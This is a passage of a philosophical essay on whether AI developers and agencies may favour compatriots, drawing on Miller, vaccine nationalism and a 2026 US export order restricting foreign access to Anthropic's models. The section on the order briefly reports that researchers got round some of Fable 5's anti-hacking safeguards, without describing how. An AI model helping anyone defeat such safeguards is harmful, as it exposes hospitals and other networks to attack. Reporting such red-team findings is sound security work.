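There is less evidence about who gains. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports Anthropic's warning that AI could raise living standards broadly while most of the benefits go to the wealthy. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports a similar warning from a United Nations panel. In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank is more hopeful, noting that AI already speeds up medical screening and gives farmers better weather forecasts, and that poorer countries can benefit without building the largest models. Rich countries may also lose more work. Roy's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* reports the bank's finding that jobs in rich countries are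 over three times as likely as those in poorer countries to be exposed to automation by generative AI.

Home priority probably didn't cause most of the gap in use, so ending it would not close the gap. The United States has most of the leading developers, yet only 33% of its working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which put it 21st in the world. Income, electricity and internet access seem to matter more than who builds the models. But Scheffler's objection requires only that Anna and Ben were already richer than Carl when they began to favour each other, not that their bond made them rich.

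### Does home priority make outsiders worse off?

Carl lost his even chance of help but kept his bucket. If home priority in AI works the same way, it benefits compatriots and leaves outsiders with what they had. This seems broadly true of medical care. If American patients get a better cancer test first, patients in Ghana are no sicker than before and may later receive a version with fewer faults.

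Markets are different, because one firm's gain can be another firm's loss. Suppose bookkeeping firms in Ohio and Accra both want a German hospital's business, and each can do the work for $90,000. An AI company then gives American firms a new model a year early, and the Ohio firm's costs fall to $50,000. The Accra firm loses the contract. In Lazar's example of the cheaper shop, the losing shopkeeper has no complaint, but he was free to copy his rival. The Accra firm couldn't do the same because a rule based on nationality stopped it from buying the model. Its complaint is against the institution that made the rule, not the Ohio firm, and that complaint has to be weighed against the German hospital's savings.

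Outsiders can also lose bargaining power. A chocolate company with an AI model that predicts the next cocoa harvest knows when to buy. Unless Ghanaian growers have the same forecast, they will sell too cheaply. The company then gains at the growers' expense, and no more cocoa is produced.

Governments face a similar problem when they buy AI services. The World Bank advises poorer countries to make sure their systems work with several providers, so that they don't depend on one. Being able to switch protects them less if every provider puts its home country first. Ghana can threaten to leave an American supplier for a Chinese one, but the threat is weak if both would serve Ghana last.

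Security is the clearest case. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. If an agency patches hospitals at home a month before foreign hospitals that use the same software, it may put the foreign hospitals in more danger than if it had done nothing. Criminals may also turn to them because the hospitals at home have become harder to attack.

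Seglow's second reply cannot justify favouring compatriots in cases like these, because it allows extra help for them only if outsiders still receive everything they would otherwise have had. A month's delay in sending the patch fails that test. Abizadeh and Gilabert's last question also becomes relevant, because the agency would be exposing foreign patients to a new danger as well as failing to help them. The agency could avoid this by releasing the patch everywhere at once, and it could still send its engineers to hospitals at home first.

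### When the institution is in a poorer country

The objection that favouring compatriots wrongs people who are already worse off has little force when the compatriots are the worse-off group. If a Ghanaian agency acquired a capable AI system and protected Ghanaian hospitals first, a hospital in Ohio would usually have another protector. If justice depends on how people fare relative to one another, the agency's rule may even make things more just, because it narrows the gap in protection between Ghanaian and American hospitals.

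Bascara goes further, arguing that people in a poor country that suffers injustice in the world economy may work to help their compatriots even if they could do more good in a country that is worse off still. One reason is that freeing themselves gives them something that rescue by others can't, such as practice in governing themselves. Another is that they know their own situation. She mentions the Philippine delegate to the 2013 climate talks in Warsaw. He spoke just after a typhoon had killed people close to him, which gave his words an authority that a sympathetic foreigner's would have lacked.

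Both reasons apply to AI. The World Bank thinks poorer countries will gain most if they adapt AI to their own languages, institutions and needs. A Ghanaian agency is better placed to do this for Ghana than a company in San Francisco. The engineers the agency trained would also make Ghana less dependent on foreign suppliers.

Bascara, however, defends priority only over foreigners who are about as needy or slightly needier, not over those who are much needier. Suppose the Ghanaian agency has to choose between a hospital at home and one in Malawi, a considerably poorer country, which puts Ghana in Anna's position. The agency may choose the home hospital if the Malawian one is in slightly more danger, but not if the Malawian hospital's intensive care systems are about to fail and the home hospital has only a minor flaw.

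Bascara also treats a poor country as a single unit and accepts that some of its citizens are not oppressed. Her argument is about escaping poverty, so an agency that began with private clinics for the richest families in Accra could hardly appeal to it. A Ghanaian AI company could appeal to the argument if it trained local staff and built tools the country needed, but not if it only had its registered office there.

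She intends the priority to be temporary, to level an unfair contest. If Ghana became as rich as France and its agency still put Ghanaian hospitals first, the agency would need a different defence. People in poorer countries could then make the complaint against it that Carl made against Anna and Ben.

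## How much priority could be justified, and over which goods?

A mother may buy her daughter a violin instead of giving the money to a stranger's child, but she may not steal the other child's violin. Duties to compatriots, if there are any, have similar limits. David Miller, who defends such duties on the basis of shared nationality, has tried to define them.

### Miller's four duties to outsiders

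Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, divides the duty to respect human rights into four, and gives nationality a different role in each:

- Everyone must refrain from violating other people's basic rights. This requires strict impartiality, so a state may not violate foreigners' rights even to gain large benefits for its own people.
- States must provide the resources that basic rights require, but they may give their own members' interests extra weight.
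- States must protect people against violations by others, and may again give their own members extra weight.
- Outsiders may need help because whoever was responsible for them has failed. Miller thinks the duty to step in is fairly weak, and that social justice at home usually comes first.

Miller illustrates the strict duty with a trolley problem, quoted in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*. A runaway trolley is about to kill a bystander's compatriot, and the bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill a foreigner instead. Miller thinks switching it would be wrong. A security agency would face a similar choice if malicious software were about to reach a hospital at home and the agency's AI system could stop it only by diverting it to a hospital abroad. On Miller's view, the agency may not divert the software. If both hospitals were already under attack and the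 agency could defend only one, it could give the home patients extra weight.

Miller's lecture *And Who is My Neighbour?* describes universal duties as mainly duties not to cause harm, but states can also acquire duties to help particular outsiders. Britain had issued passports to Kenyan Asians, so it owed them protection when Kenya's government turned hostile in 1968. It also owed something to the interpreters who helped its troops in Afghanistan. An AI company could similarly acquire a duty to a foreign hospital that had helped test its model, or that its model had harmed.

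The ranking has no numbers. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) objects that Miller leaves unclear how strong the positive duties to foreigners are compared with those to compatriots. This is a serious gap for an agency with a list of hospitals, because "extra weight" could mean valuing a compatriot's life slightly more than a foreigner's or ten times more.

### Imposed risk and withheld benefits

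Some decisions about AI clearly impose a risk on outsiders. An agency does this if it breaks into a foreign hospital's network or releases a patch at home a month before releasing it abroad. Other decisions only withhold a benefit, such as when a company offers a better cancer test at home first.

Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose criminals use a company's model to shut down hospitals abroad. If only the criminals violated the patients' rights, and the company merely failed to protect them, Miller would let compatriots count for more. But a company that could foresee and prevent the misuse is in much the same position as a man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. He has done more than fail to protect the children, even though he shoots nobody, and it would be no excuse that the playground was in another country. If such a company trained its model to refuse to help with attacks on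 American power stations but not Ghanaian ones, it would violate Miller's strict duty.

Strict impartiality is more workable as a demand for the same standard of safety everywhere than as a ban on ever exposing foreigners to risk. Almost any useful technology could kill someone, so such a ban would rule out nearly all of them. Under the same-standard version, if a company would spend $50 million on a safeguard to save ten Americans, it should spend that much to save ten Ghanaians.

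Risk is also easier to justify to people who share the benefits. If criminals have stolen a model that a hospital in Accra isn't allowed to use to defend itself, the hospital bears the risk and gets nothing in return. The company that developed the model therefore can't treat access as a gift.

Miller is more permissive when an institution only withholds a benefit, but he still sets a limit. He borrows from Cicero the idea of duties of liberality, which apply when someone can help another person while losing almost nothing, for instance by letting them take a light from her fire. Miller suggests that these duties could cover scientific knowledge and technical advances today. He thinks a country that refused to share them out of spite, or to keep its advantage over others, would be acting illiberally.

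A finished software patch fits this description well, but an engineer's time doesn't. Access to a model is a mixed case, because computing power costs money but foreign users can pay for it. A government may also keep a model from foreigners because it fears attacks, which is a better reason than wanting to stay ahead. Miller adds that nobody has a duty to create a universal welfare state, so he wouldn't require a rich country to give everyone abroad the AI services it gives its own people.

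### Which AI goods does citizenship cover?

Even a strong duty may apply to only a few things. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* discusses the philosopher Sarah Stroud's example of a cellist in your quintet who needs a new bow and can't afford one. You might be permitted to buy her the bow with money that could have gone to famine relief, because the quintet can't play without it. You would have no such reason to pay her other bills. Parents, by contrast, have reason to care about nearly everything in their child's life.

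The paper argues that compatriots are more like the quintet than like a family. Their relationship covers many interests, including health, safety and education, but only when they deal with each other through their shared institutions. Suppose the survivors of a plane crash on a desert island come from many countries, and two of them are compatriots who have never met. Most people would think neither should give the other more than an equal share of the food.

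Now suppose a small ship arrives with room for only some of the survivors. If it belongs to one country's navy, the crew have a reason to take their compatriots first, because the navy is an institution that compatriots share. A fishing boat isn't such an institution, so even if its crew happen to come from the same country, they should take whoever most needs help.

An agency is like the navy, and an AI company is usually like the fishing boat. The paper argues that the fishing crew's use of their country's schools and roads is too weak a connection, because if it were enough, every meeting between compatriots would count. The same argument applies to an AI company whose engineers went to public universities. But if a government hired the company to protect the country's hospitals, the company would be more like a fishing boat that the navy had chartered, at least while it did that work.

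The distinction affects the goods that an institution shares out:

- Protection is the clearest case for home priority when an agency provides it, because citizens set up agencies partly to keep one another safe.
- Income is inside the relationship when it passes through the treasury, as tax on AI profits does. A company's dividends are outside it.
- Access is inside it when a government buys a model for its schools or courts, but not when a company decides which customers to serve.
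- Citizens can reasonably claim a special say over how their own government uses AI. That doesn't entitle them to decide alone who in other countries may use a model.
- Risk is different, because even a partiality that covers national defence may be too weak to justify harming foreigners.

An attack can also make nationality relevant if the victims were targeted for it. In the paper's example, terrorists attack two beach resorts, each full of holidaymakers from one country, because of the guests' nationality. The victims then have a reason to help their compatriots first. Similarly, if a hostile government attacked American hospitals because they were American, the case for defending them first would be stronger than if criminals had attacked whichever hospitals seemed likely to pay.

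The argument is weaker when it depends on who supplied something. In one example, an attacker is about to remove a man's life-saving medical device, and you can stop him only by throwing a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. The paper considers the objection that its view would forbid throwing the grenade if the man owned the device but allow it if the state had issued the device. It replies that public provision makes a significant moral difference, and that its conclusions about war would hold even if this were wrong. Most people will find the difference too small to decide who lives. The ship example is more convincing because it depends on who does the rescuing. An agency could therefore treat public and private hospitals in its own country alike.

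None of this establishes how strong the partiality is. The paper stresses that reasons with a narrow scope can be weak or strong, so an agency that is permitted to favour hospitals at home still needs to know how much benefit to people abroad it may give up to do so.

### A threshold for vaccines

Governments faced that question in the Covid-19 pandemic, when some rich countries bought far more vaccine than they could use. Canada had options to buy more than ten doses per resident. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) proposed a limit called "fair priority for residents". Under this limit, a government may keep only the doses it needs to hold its residents' deaths at a noncrisis level, and it must also take reasonable public health measures. Beyond that, it must do its part to share doses with other countries.

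A noncrisis level is roughly the number of deaths in a bad flu season. *Sobre la ética del nacionalismo de las vacunas* (Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a Spanish translation of the paper, gives the example of the United States in 2017–18, when flu killed about 60,000 people, or 0.2 in every thousand. The count for Covid-19 includes indirect deaths, such as those of patients who couldn't get ordinary treatment because hospitals were full. Reasonable measures include masks and air filters but not long lockdowns or school closures.

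The rule is meant to respect two claims. A government's right to rule depends partly on protecting its residents' basic interests, so it may deal with an emergency at home first. Foreigners whose lives are in danger also have a strong claim to a share of the vaccine. By mid-July 2021, for example, Peru had recorded almost 200,000 deaths from Covid-19 in a population of 32.5 million. Once deaths at home have fallen to an ordinary level, more doses would mainly free residents from mild restrictions, and Emanuel and colleagues don't think this can outweigh other people's survival.

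Emanuel and colleagues count deaths because death is irreversible and easier to measure than most other harms. They use flu as the benchmark because it holds each country to its own past behaviour. A government that declared no emergency in a bad flu season can't easily claim that a similar number of deaths is an emergency now. They accept that this works badly for poor countries, where high flu deaths may reflect a lack of money rather than a judgement about acceptable risk.

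Emanuel and colleagues also answer the objection that countries which paid for vaccine research deserve more of the vaccine. These countries already get their doses first, and the research was international. Chile, for instance, supplies a compound from the quillay tree for several vaccines. They add that a hospital shouldn't give a scarce liver to the patient who can pay most or to one who has donated to research on liver disease. Much of this applies to AI too.

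Another objection is that badly run governments would waste the doses. Emanuel and colleagues agree that nobody should send vaccines to a country that can't use them. But Britain, Israel and the United States all controlled infections poorly at first and then vaccinated people efficiently, so a government's bad record at one task is weak evidence that it will do badly at another. Withholding doses would also punish people for their government's mistakes.

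### Disagreement about the threshold

People can accept the rule for different reasons. The philosopher Cécile Fabre, who helped write it, says in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that she has never felt it right to save a compatriot from a burning building before a stranger from Madagascar. She regards their lives as "strictly equal" and accepts the rule only as second best, because national authorities are usually best placed to vaccinate people and a government that ignored high death rates at home would lose its residents' trust, which would damage public services. Some of her colleagues think the rule itself strikes the right moral balance.

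Fabre also stresses that the priority is for residents, including people in the country illegally. Like Blake's argument, the rule would therefore cover a Ghanaian nurse in Ohio but give an agency no special duty to an American living in Accra.

Some critics think the threshold allows too much priority. *Stockpiling Basic Medical Equipment for Public Health Emergencies* contrasts it with the philosopher Nicole Hassoun's view that residence and nationality have no ethical relevance. Fredette (2025), in *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice*, objects that the threshold treats rich countries as bystanders. He takes Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond and asks what would change if the passer-by had helped to put the child there. Fredette argues that colonialism, unfair trade and greenhouse gas emissions have made people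 in poorer countries more vulnerable to disease, so justice may require vaccinating them first.

There are objections from the other side too. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* judges vaccine nationalism immoral by the standards of medical ethics, but points out that measures against the pandemic also caused unemployment, hunger and violent conflict. A government could reasonably say that preventing these harms is part of its job. Emanuel and colleagues partly accept this, since they let a country vaccinate enough people to end severe restrictions, but not keep doses just so that residents can stop wearing masks.

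To apply the rule to hospital software, an agency would need a threshold like the flu standard. It could use the number of deaths that the country already tolerated from ordinary computer failures in hospitals. It would also have to ask whether domestic hospitals had taken cheap precautions, such as keeping offline backups. A hospital that refused to make backups couldn't claim that only the agency's engineers could save its patients. Deaths from cyberattacks are probably harder to count than deaths from a virus, so people would argue more about when an agency had reached the threshold.

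Governments could reduce these arguments by agreeing on a standard in advance. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that rich countries sign a treaty, which would assure each government that the others were sharing too. The World Health Organization's framework for pandemic flu is a partial precedent. According to *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, the organization's 194 member states adopted a system for giving affected countries timely access to vaccines on the basis of risk and need.

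### What drug companies owe

In *What are the obligations of pharmaceutical companies in a global health emergency?* (2021), Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues argue that drug companies have special obligations because the world can't end a pandemic without their ability to develop and make vaccines. That ability alone doesn't settle what a company must do, so they look for an arrangement that produces vaccine quickly, distributes it fairly, lets companies keep investing and lets the public hold them to account.

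They compare four arrangements:

- Companies charge rich countries more and poor countries less. Rich countries can still buy up the early doses.
- Companies share their patents and knowledge. This helps other producers, but new factories take months or years to build.
- Companies sell some doses directly to governments and the rest through an international body.
- An international body buys and distributes every dose. This might be fairest, but it needs more cooperation than governments have shown.

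Emanuel and colleagues favoured a mixed approach for Covid-19, in which companies would limit direct sales while supplying an international body, vary their prices and share their knowledge. If the poorest countries needed 30% of doses to reduce deaths, for example, companies should cap sales to all other countries at 70% and send the poorest countries their share from the start. They should charge the international body no more than the cost of making each additional dose, and publish their contracts.

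This account includes no duty for a company to put its home country first. Emanuel and colleagues treat government pressure on companies to do so as an obstacle to fair distribution. So although a government may deal with an emergency at home before it shares, a company should divide its supply by need from the beginning.

Bozorgmehr and Jahn (2021), in *Obligations in a global health emergency*, reply that the concern about keeping the industry sustainable implicitly supports the existing patent system. They write that Brazil was paying Pfizer double its total budget for routine immunisation in 2021. Emanuel and colleagues want companies to share their knowledge, but worry that investors would move their money elsewhere if nobody paid for it.

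An AI company could follow most of this advice by reserving engineers for the hospitals in greatest danger, charging poor countries less and publishing its agreements with governments. Sharing knowledge is more complicated, because a vaccine recipe only helps factories make more vaccine, while details of an AI system that finds software flaws could also help criminals.

### A hundred hospital networks

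An invented case illustrates how different amounts of priority for compatriots affect the number of deaths averted. Suppose an institution can secure 100 hospital networks this year, and there are 60 unprotected networks in its home country and 240 abroad. Hospitals at home have better equipment and more staff, so securing one of their networks averts 0.2 deaths on average, compared with 0.6 abroad. Suppose also that the home country normally tolerates about six deaths a year from hospital computer failures. There would be twelve if the institution secured no home networks, so it could bring the number down to six by securing 30 of them.

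| Plan | Secured at home | Secured abroad | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Threshold | 30 | 70 | 48 |
| Home first | 60 | 40 | 36 |

Compared with serving the greatest need, putting home first leads to 24 more deaths and the threshold leads to 12 more. Someone could defend putting home first by giving compatriots' lives more weight, but they would have to count a compatriot's life as more than three times a foreigner's, because a repair at home averts a third as many deaths as one abroad. If a compatriot's life counts twice as much, securing a home network is worth 0.4 of a foreigner's life and securing a foreign one is worth 0.6.

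Cécile Fabre's belief that lives are equal supports the plan that prevents 60 deaths, though she would accept a threshold for practical reasons. Singer's view also supports it, and Goodin's rule does too unless the foreign hospitals have another capable protector. On Andrew Mason's view of citizenship, the answer depends on whether home patients count more than three times as much as foreign patients.

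The simple view that a state must always serve its own citizens supports securing the home networks first. Miller's ranking may support this too, because he thinks the duty to step in where other governments have failed is weak. But he would have to explain why justice at home required the institution to secure all 60 home networks before any abroad.

Emanuel and colleagues' rule for governments supports the threshold, but no fixed weight for compatriots' lives makes it the best plan. If a compatriot counts twice as much as a foreigner, greatest need scores 60, the threshold 54 and home first 48. If a compatriot counts four times as much, the scores are 60, 66 and 72, and at three times as much, all three plans score 60. A defender of the threshold therefore has to say that compatriots' claims become weaker once deaths at home fall to an ordinary level. That may be hard to explain to a patient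 who depends on the thirty-first home network, since her death would be no less bad than those the agency has already prevented. The need for public trust is probably a better defence.

A company that followed the advice for drug companies would divide its work by need. The unprotected networks abroad account for 144 of the 156 expected deaths, or about 92%, so the company would secure 92 networks abroad and 8 at home. This would avert almost 57 deaths.

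These results depend heavily on how unequal the need is. If securing a foreign network also averted 0.2 deaths, every plan would avert 20 deaths, so home priority would lose no lives. At 0.3 deaths, the greatest-need plan would avert 30, the threshold plan 27 and the home-first plan 24, and a compatriot would have to count more than 1.5 times as much as a foreigner to justify putting home first. At 2 deaths, a compatriot would have to count more than ten times as much. In the earlier choice between a home hospital with 10,000 patients and a foreign one with 12,000, the figure is only 1.2. Someone could therefore favour the home hospital in that case and still reject home priority here.

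The institution should also estimate what its repairs would achieve. If half the repairs abroad would fail because nobody there could maintain them, the expected benefit of each would fall from 0.6 deaths averted to 0.3. The institution would need evidence for that failure rate.

The conflict would disappear if the home country were in greater danger. A Ghanaian agency that prevented 0.6 deaths with each repair at home and 0.2 with each repair abroad would repair Ghana's networks first even if it gave Ghanaians no extra weight.

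The weights also matter less if the institution helped to cause the danger. If criminals were attacking hospitals with a model that a company had released carelessly, Miller's strict duty would apply, and the company couldn't give compatriots three times as much weight as foreigners, or even 1.2 times as much. Under Fredette's argument, the company might even have to put the foreign hospitals first when the danger was the same everywhere.

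## What happened when access to AI models was divided by nationality?

In June 2026 the US government made access to advanced AI depend on nationality. For eighteen days Anthropic needed a licence to let most foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The episode is an imperfect test of home priority, because officials said they were acting for national security. A government can exclude someone because she might misuse a model, or pass it to someone who would, without holding that her interests count for less.

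### Who had Mythos before the order

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws, in early April with about 50 partners. They included Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). All five are American, but that doesn't prove that Anthropic was putting Americans first. People all over the world use Linux and Windows, so repairing either one also protects people outside the United States.

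The Next Web (2026) reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks relied on. No European institution could see the findings. A bank that doesn't know about a flaw can't watch for attacks on it, even if someone in California is already fixing it.

In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives its reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. A shortage would be a reason to limit the number of companies regardless of their nationality. But Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

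The expansion on 2 June brought in many more foreign partners. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that organisations in India, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries gained access. Fewer than ten were Indian, and nobody has disclosed their names. India's technology ministry and its software industry association had both held meetings to ask for access.

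Apart from India, every country on that list is rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic chose partners by how much harm an attack on their code could do. This criterion counts everyone equally, but it disadvantages small countries. Ghana has about 35 million people, so an attack confined to Ghana could not affect the 100 million people that Anthropic estimated for most of its partners. Lobbying may also have mattered, since India and the EU can press an American company for access in a way that Malawi can't.

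Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model around the end of May. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reported that the two sides were still discussing how to make that access secure. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, wrote that the June order cut ENISA off. The agency had probably not yet received the access it was offered.

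### The order of 12 June and its reversal

Anthropic released both new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use for hacking and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models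 stayed available, and a few early partners, including Cisco, kept the preview version of Mythos.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

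Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the partial return on 26 June. Lutnick's letter that day also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

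Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA began testing it about three months after the offer but didn't get the newer version, 5.1. The British government's AI testing institute reportedly didn't get 5.1 either.

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a cyber weapon. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

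Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. Earlier in the year, the government had blacklisted the company for refusing to allow some military uses of its models. To the extent that the order was retaliation, it is not evidence about duties to compatriots.

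### Security or a preference for compatriots?

Someone who gave equal weight to every person could still want to keep a hacking tool from a Russian spy, who might use it against hospitals in Ghana as well as in Ohio. But she would want the rule to exclude compatriots who posed the same danger and admit foreigners who posed none.

The government's treatment of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, comes close to meeting this standard. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier from Glasswing shortly after the June expansion, and that Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom employed only seven people in China, but its parent group has large semiconductor and energy interests there. The evidence may have been thin, but the government objected to the group's ties with China rather than its nationality. An American company with the same ties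 should also have been removed.

The order of 12 June doesn't meet the standard. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet restricted every foreigner. For example, the order covered a nurse in Canada but not a criminal in Chicago. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent.

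I think the order applied only to foreigners because export law gave the Commerce Department some power over their access, but not over Americans using a model at home. A defender could say that officials in a hurry need a crude rule, and that blocking only Chinese and Russian users might fail because a spy could use an account in Toronto. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why Americans were exempt, since a spy could also use an account in Chicago. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it altogether, they weren't trying to save it for Americans. The order is therefore weaker evidence of home priority than its wording suggests.

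Partiality can also affect whose safety officials consider. Suppose barring foreigners would prevent attacks that would kill ten people, one of them American, but would also stop foreign hospitals from finding security flaws, which would lead to fifteen deaths abroad. An agency that counted everyone equally would leave access open, while one that counted only Americans would bar foreigners, and either could cite security as its reason.

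It is hard to tell which kind of reasoning officials used in June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one. That makes it less likely that anyone had estimated what hospitals and other defenders abroad would lose.

### Residents and colleagues

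The order didn't apply to all foreigners. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, such controls exempt permanent residents, refugees and people with political asylum, but not students, researchers or businesspeople on temporary visas.

The order would have barred a Ghanaian engineer who had worked in San Francisco on a temporary visa for six years, but not an American who had just come home after twenty years in Accra. The engineer would have obeyed American law and paid American taxes throughout those six years, so on Blake's account of coercion and Sangiovanni's account of reciprocity, she has at least as strong a claim as the American. Mason's account of citizenship would favour the American, but it gives no reason to exempt permanent residents, as the order did, because they aren't citizens. So the order's dividing line doesn't match any of these theories.

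Dividing access by nationality makes more sense as a guess about where knowledge will end up. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to her home country. A visiting student may well go home, though a refugee probably won't. This is another security reason, but it is weak for most users of an AI model, who send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work).

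The rule was hardest to justify for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Some of them may have helped build the models, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow larger shares for people who contribute effort and skill. Under Hurka's argument from shared history, they would also have a stronger claim on the company than an American who had never dealt with it. Rozenshtein warned that controls like these could shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

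### What Americans lost

Restricting AI access by nationality can shut out compatriots too, if the provider can't tell them from foreigners and closes access to everyone. For two weeks no American customer could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. People usually defend priority for compatriots by pointing to what compatriots gain. In this case the only possible gain was in security, but CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argued that the order had hurt the people who defend networks against attack.

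Some of the harm to Americans would have occurred even without the shutdown. One company that used Fable 5 sued the government because it had employees in Canada and couldn't easily work with a tool that only some of its staff were allowed to use. Many Glasswing partners also maintain code for other organisations. If a French software company can't scan its hospital records system, any hospital in Ohio that uses the system stays exposed.

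With a month's notice, Anthropic might have been able to check nationality and keep serving Americans. That would have been much closer to real home priority, and it would have given foreigners a stronger complaint. Scheffler's distributive objection applies when better-off people gain an advantage over others. It had little force against the actual shutdown, because Americans also had no access for those two weeks.

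### Judging the three decisions

On accounts that base duties on nationality or citizenship, a company usually has no duty to prefer compatriots, so Anthropic could choose its partners for the good they would do worldwide. Its general promise to benefit humanity also supported choosing them this way. Mason's view would support the government's order if it made citizens safer, and also the decision to readmit American operators of critical infrastructure first. Lazar's view would support putting courts and electoral registers first. It fits less well with the list of 26 June, which included many of the largest American companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

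Blake and Sangiovanni would object most to the treatment of foreign residents. The return of access on 26 June partly corrected this by readmitting the foreign staff of approved organisations. People abroad were also owed a justification, though a less demanding one on Blake's view.

Benvenisti's theory of trusteeship requires a government to hear the foreigners whom its decisions affect. An emergency might excuse Lutnick from consulting anyone on the evening of 12 June, but not during the next two weeks. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Anthropic's first allocation had a similar fault for as long as European banks couldn't learn what Mythos had found in their own systems.

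Goodin could approve of the first allocation as a division of labour, since a few companies that maintain widely used software can protect people everywhere. He would worry about countries with neither a partner in the programme nor an AI system of their own. He could also accept the US government checking American organisations first, because it knows them and can inspect them, provided other governments could do the same for theirs. But while the controls lasted, a hospital in Ghana needed the US government's permission even if Ghana's government trusted it completely.

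Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone is entitled to benefit significantly eventually. Losing Fable 5 for less than three weeks probably wouldn't violate that entitlement, but a long wait for Mythos 5 might, unless the repairs Mythos 5 made possible reached foreign hospitals quickly. Caney would accept danger, but not nationality, as a reason to exclude someone, so he would ask for evidence of the danger each group posed. Under the threshold rule for vaccines, the government could deal with an emergency at home first but would have to start sharing once the emergency was over.

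The staged return is better evidence of home priority than the order itself. From 26 June, a Ghanaian engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a hospital in Accra. Officials evidently no longer thought that foreign nationality alone made access too dangerous. They may have trusted the approved organisations because they could inspect and punish them, which is an agent-neutral reason. But the British testing institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and it is hard to see why it would be a greater risk than a hundred American institutions.

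A Commerce Department spokesman said that the aim had been to protect America's security and also to keep the country the global leader in AI. This leadership counts as a benefit to compatriots alone unless someone can show that it also benefits everyone else. Seeking leadership doesn't always mean excluding foreigners, though. GovCon Wire quotes Lutnick as saying that the work to approve Fable 5 would strengthen American leadership. The approval gave the model back to foreigners too.

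After 30 June, export licensing no longer kept foreign partners from using Mythos 5. Anthropic was still working with the government on when to admit them, so both shared responsibility for the delay. Some of it may have been reasonable. ENISA and Anthropic spent months negotiating the terms of access, and a tool that finds flaws in other people's software has to be stored securely. The need for security would justify holding every partner to the same standard, but not making foreign partners that already met it wait longer.

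### How much do other models reduce the cost?

Being shut out of an AI model matters less if another is nearly as good. When Anthropic tested the Amazon researchers' findings, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including a small one of its own, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Foreigners therefore lost very little of their ability to do that kind of work.

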